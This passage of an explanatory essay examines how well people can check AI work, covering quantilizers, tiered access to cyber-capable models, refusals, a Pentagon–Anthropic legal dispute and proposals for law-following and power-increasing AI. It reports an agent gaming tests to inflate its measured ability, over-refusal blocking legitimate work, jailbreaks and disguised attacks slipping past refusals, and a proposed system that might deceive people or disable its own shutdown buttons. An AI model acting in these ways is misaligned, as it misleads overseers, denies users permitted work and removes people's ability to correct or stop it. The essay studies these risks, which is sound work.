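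GPT-5.6 Sol was working as an agent in these tests, so it is not strictly a tool, but a user who checked only whether the tests passed would have estimated its ability at more than 20 times the figure from METR's usual method. As developers correct such behaviour, METR might become more concerned if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. In that case, developers would have optimized another proxy, the absence of detected cheating.

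In the second case, the people who checked the work knew the subject extremely well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

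The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, so a reader who judged by the amount of work would have been impressed. The authors saw that the conclusions didn't follow. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents had abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so this was a failure of research judgment more than a Goodhart effect. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

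Ordinary expert review is much less reliable than review by someone who has spent months on the question, and few users have done that for the questions they ask a tool. In each of two experiments, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many AI-generated papers and report only the acceptances. If each bad paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

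### Proofs that a machine can check

For some tasks, a program can check the whole result. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof because each step follows fixed rules. The user doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the tool that wrote it. The error in the earlier equation is almost zero, so a longer search does no harm unless it finds a flaw in the checking program.

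The user still has to state correctly what she wants proved. Suppose she asks for a program that sorts a list and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. She also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but a specification for an aircraft's control software may have hundreds of conditions, and a missing one may be much harder to notice.

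Formal checking suits the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians can state exactly what would count as a proof. Such checking would not have protected the user with the fusion generator. Nobody has a formal definition of a design that people can't turn into a weapon, and she would have had to think of that requirement before she could ask for a proof.

### Using AI to check AI

An AI system could suggest the question she missed. She might ask the tool what could go wrong with the generator, or a designer might make the tool raise the subject unprompted. One commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposed a system that would help only once it believed the user understood the implications of what she wanted. That would deal with dangers the system can recognize and explain. If it answered that the design was safe for reasons she couldn't follow, she would again have to take its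 word for it.

A second checker can help a lot if its mistakes differ from the user's. In the cancer example, the user wrongly approved one harmful plan in 1,000. If an AI checker has the same error rate and errs independently, only one harmful plan in a million passes both checks. With one acceptable plan in a million, the two would then approve about as many acceptable plans as harmful ones, whereas the user alone approved about 1,000 harmful plans for each acceptable one. If the AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the user, the second check doesn't help. A checker trained to agree with human ratings might share many of her mistakes.

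Kirgis and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence about AI checkers. The two agents could ask a separate AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools to assess their drafts. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

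These reviewers would have helped a person decide whether to trust the papers. Their accuracy is still uncertain, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if developers trained agents to satisfy it. This training would also make the reviewer a proxy under heavy optimization, so developers would need an independent check that they never used in training.

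### Searching less hard

A user can also avoid the extremes where a proxy is least reliable. A quantilizer, a design proposed by AI researcher Jessica Taylor, starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a competent person might come up with. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction, say 1%, and picks one of those at random.

Taylor's bound limits the harm this can do, even if the user has no idea which plans are harmful. For any cost that is never negative,

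expected cost of the chosen plan ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary plan

A quantilizer chooses at random from only the top-scoring fraction q of plans, so each of those plans is 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the tool drew from all the plans. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are in that fraction, and the expected harm rises by a factor of 1/q. If an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a plan chosen with q at 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. A tool that always picks the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because that plan might be the disastrous one.

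This caution can sacrifice little value. With the normal errors used earlier, a random plan from the top 1% is worth 1.88 on average, slightly more than the best of 100. With Cauchy errors, such a plan is worth only 0.03 on average, because the bound limits harm but does not make a bad proxy more informative.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* doubts that such weak selection can achieve much more than picking at random. A commenter who had worked through the same problems thought this too dismissive. How much it can achieve depends on how rare good plans are. If one ordinary plan in five is good, choosing from the top 1% should work well as long as the proxy is reasonable. If only one in a million would cure the disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. The user could make q smaller, but the guarantee would weaken in proportion.

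The bound also requires that the ordinary plans are safe on average, and it covers only one choice. Over 1,000 separate choices, a one-in-10,000 risk could add up to about 10%. If a disaster depends on a particular combination of ten choices, each made with q at 1%, the factor of 100 applies ten times, giving a combined factor of 10²⁰, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Checking the results between choices would help with any harm that becomes visible before the last one.

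## Wide access, restricted access and tools that refuse

A quantilizer searches less hard than a maximizer, whoever is using it. Developers and governments can also choose to give a strong tool to nearly everyone, restrict it to approved users, or release it widely but train it to refuse some requests.

Wide access lets users balance one another, but it also gives the tool to attackers. In the earlier illustration, 100 million users included 100 attackers. At the same rate, 20,000 approved users would include an expected 0.02. That figure is too low, because attackers would try especially hard to get approved or steal the tool. Restricting access also gives the approved users abilities that nobody else can match.

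A tool that refuses to attack other people's systems can restrain both criminals and approved users. But such a tool no longer serves only its user's goals. Whoever decides what it refuses has a veto over every user, and may be able to keep a version that doesn't refuse.

None of these arrangements gives the user a better way to check a result. Refusal also adds a proxy, because the tool has to estimate a request's harm from how the request looks. The GTG-1002 hackers exploited this by splitting their attack into tasks that resembled ordinary security work. The tool would not have refused the user who asked for a fusion generator, because her request looked harmless.

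| Arrangement | Misuse | Concentration of power | Goodhart effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | More attackers have the tool, but so do defenders | Lower, if computing power is also widely spread | More people can find errors, but may share blind spots |
| Restricted access | Fewer attackers, unless they steal access | Higher, because outsiders can't match approved users | Users may be more expert, but fewer outsiders check their work |
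| Wide access with refusals | Lower for requests that look harmful | Lower among users, higher for whoever writes the rules | Attackers disguise requests, and the tool blocks some harmless ones |

### Why better alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligning an AI system, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want, can make it more dangerous in the wrong hands. They are writing about future AI agents that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned agent might take power from humanity, and whoever controlled an aligned one could do the same. Alignment may remove the first danger but create the second, because people can't carry out a long plan with a system they can't direct.

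Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument depends on whom the system serves, a group they call the alignment target, A. Suppose a route planner serves only drivers and sends thousands of them down a quiet residential street. The residents are outside A, so nothing in the planner's goal limits how much it harms them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a far more capable system could harm those outside A without limit, and any members of A who controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else.

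Simon Friederich argued that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that A could include everyone whose interests matter morally. A planner with that target would take the residents into account, but would sometimes deny a driver the quickest route. It would also need a way to weigh one person's interests against another's.

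They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares a user's present goals but may not follow later changes, while a dynamically aligned one keeps up with them. Suppose a man asks a self-driving car to take him home, then decides to follow his former partner instead. A statically aligned car might drive him home, while a dynamically aligned one would follow her. Dynamic alignment therefore makes long, complicated misuse easier than static alignment does, but a statically aligned system may become misaligned as people's goals change. A tool that takes a new goal with each request is closer to the dynamic kind.

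Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then examine how developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless using ratings from humans or, in constitutional AI, from another model. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to an attacker. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users keep finding inputs that get around it, called jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can remove it. The researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

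Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Developers can use it to make a model more honest or less honest, but for now they need access to the model's internals. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct its goals, has a similar drawback because malicious people could change those goals too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs. This research doesn't directly give anyone finer control over the model, though it could make badly chosen goals harder to change.

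A very capable AI agent with the goal of preventing its own misuse would probably succeed most of the time. A system without goals would not resist misuse, so making AI less like an agent may reduce the risk of misalignment while raising the risk of misuse. Developers can add a separate filter, as Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, but safety then depends on the filter and who controls it.

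Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma because the two risks don't have to move in opposite directions. A broad alignment target could reduce both. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without giving anyone precise control, but it could also leave both risks in place. Misaligned systems with limited goals might have less reason to seize power. Slower competition between developers, independent risk assessments and clearer legal liability could also lower one risk without raising the other.

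Even where the risks trade off, alignment can be worth it. Suppose it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 4%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens falls from 10.9% to 5.9%.

Whether a technique increases misuse depends on what the resulting model is compared with. Training with human ratings makes a model more dangerous than one that is too unpredictable for anyone to use. But companies would train models to be helpful anyway, because customers pay for useful ones, and a model that also refuses harmful requests is safer than one trained only to be helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative.

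### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined restricted access with refusals when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Paying customers got a version that refuses much of this work. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through the Daybreak programme.

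Daybreak has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's main models with fewer refusals. Red offers a specialized security model with almost no safeguards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. The article also reports that 2,000 organizations and workspaces use the programme, including defence organizations and law enforcement agencies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* explains that applicants must agree to provide extensive identifying information. OpenAI allows them to work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

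In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. At those rates, if an attacker made five independent attempts, at least one would get through 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and OpenAI may notice the pattern. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including separate programs that look for misuse.

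Stricter refusals also block legitimate work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 malicious ones and 9,990 legitimate ones, about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Access tiers can reduce this problem because a filter can be more lenient with a group that contains fewer attackers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

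Under this arrangement, OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to approve customers as well as a safety reason to reject them. It has also offered some defenders free credits and technical help, including up to $1 million in credits for the states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. Such help makes it less likely that only rich organizations can defend themselves, but OpenAI still chooses who receives it.

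### How long restrictions last

A developer can restrict access to its own model, but not to a rival's. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider open-weight release the most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because users can remove the safety training. The developer can't reliably recall downloaded copies. But open weights let independent researchers study a model, and they make it harder for a few companies to control the strongest AI.

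If open-weight models eventually match a restricted model, the restriction only delays wide access. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders with early access repair half of the remaining ones every two months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, attackers using it will find 12 or 13 flaws still open. If it appears after three months, they will find about 35. The longer delay helps defenders, but it also gives approved users another three months with abilities nobody else has. The same delay would help less against a biological attack, because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a software patch.

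### Written limits on gaining power

Some developers publish rules on when their models may help people gain power. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, the model should refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The criteria for legitimacy include whether the person is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether that power remains subject to checks, and whether the person is acting openly. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

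Publishing such rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A developer can also rewrite its rules or train another version without them, so they restrain users more firmly than the company. The rules also involve political judgments. A model that refuses to help with an illegitimate seizure of power has to apply somebody's idea of legitimacy, and people are most likely to disagree about that when power is at stake.

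### The dispute over military use

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, objected to limits of this kind. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," even in the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the two sides were negotiating a $200 million contract and that the department rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

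In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to exclude the company's products from military contracts. Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government under one of the laws. She found that officials had wanted to retaliate against Anthropic for criticizing them, and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check," as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports.

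In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the government's case. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this concern reasonable. It also held that the law didn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

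The majority also concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. From the department's point of view, a model trained to refuse is an unreliable tool. The majority found that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public criticism. This contradicts Lin's finding about the motive, although the two courts applied different laws.

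Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the appeals court's reasoning. The law firm notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government kept using Anthropic's models after the designation. It asks whether a logistics company would also become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

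The courts are deciding what the government may do to a supplier, but that doesn't settle who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon's position has some democratic appeal, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But a government that is abusing its power may be the user it is most important to refuse. A company's limits achieve little, though, if the government can buy an equally good model from a rival that sets none.

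### Tools that obey the law

Developers could instead base a tool's limits on the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They use "agents" to mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains that the proposal puts legal compliance above an agent's other objectives. The agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

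The proposal applies to officials as well as ordinary users. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't give AI agents official power until someone has verified that they will obey the law even when told to break it. This would restore part of the check that disappears when machines replace people who might refuse. In the earlier example, a leader's illegal plan succeeded 59% of the time once obedient machines had replaced 45 of the 50 people. If those machines all ran one model that refused such a plan nine times in ten, the plan would succeed about 6% of the time.

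A model could refuse only illegal requests. Laws are made more publicly than a company's rules, and they already apply to the user. But a great deal of harm is legal. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and a model with this rule would have met that demand. It would help with any form of mass surveillance that was legal. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law before giving the order.

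A law-following system would also have to decide which laws apply and what they mean. An agent might serve a user in one country, run on a computer in another and affect people in a third. The decision would be hardest in a constitutional crisis, as it would be for Forethought's robot soldiers. The proposal fits agents better than tools, because a tool that only gives advice may not break any law itself. Its designers would need rules about helping users to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call their work a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

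### A system that increases everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that doesn't pursue any particular person's goals. It would try to increase what all people are able to do, whatever they might want. To measure one person's power, it considers many possible goals and estimates the probability V that she would achieve each one if she tried. With the settings from their experiment,

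X = the sum of V² over all possible goals

power in bits = log₂ X

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has a 50% chance of reaching any one she picks, so she has X = 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the system prefer to give people choices they can rely on.

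The system then tries to keep the sum of everyone's 1/X low, now and in the future. This favours people with little power. If two people each have two certain options, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses an option, that person's term becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice.

The protection is weaker in a larger group. Suppose five people have two certain options each, which gives a sum of 2.5. If one person loses an option and the other four each gain one, the sum falls to 1 + 4/3, or 2.33. This counts as an improvement, so the system might leave one person with no choice to give four others a third option. A formula that penalizes inequality more would require more people to benefit, but wouldn't rule out such trades.

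The system maximizes its measure "softly," meaning it usually favours better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if their measure leaves out something important about power. Quantilizers serve a similar purpose.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world with a robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the test included only one person, it couldn't show how the system would share power between people. Their separate analysis suggests that it would usually divide resources equally and would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions.

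The same analysis found more worrying incentives. The system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if that helped them achieve more of their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it could understand. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy the system, because people would then permanently lose its help. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too.

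Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased people's total power by the system's measure. But if that measure is wrong, people might be unable to switch the system off. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for ways the design could fail.
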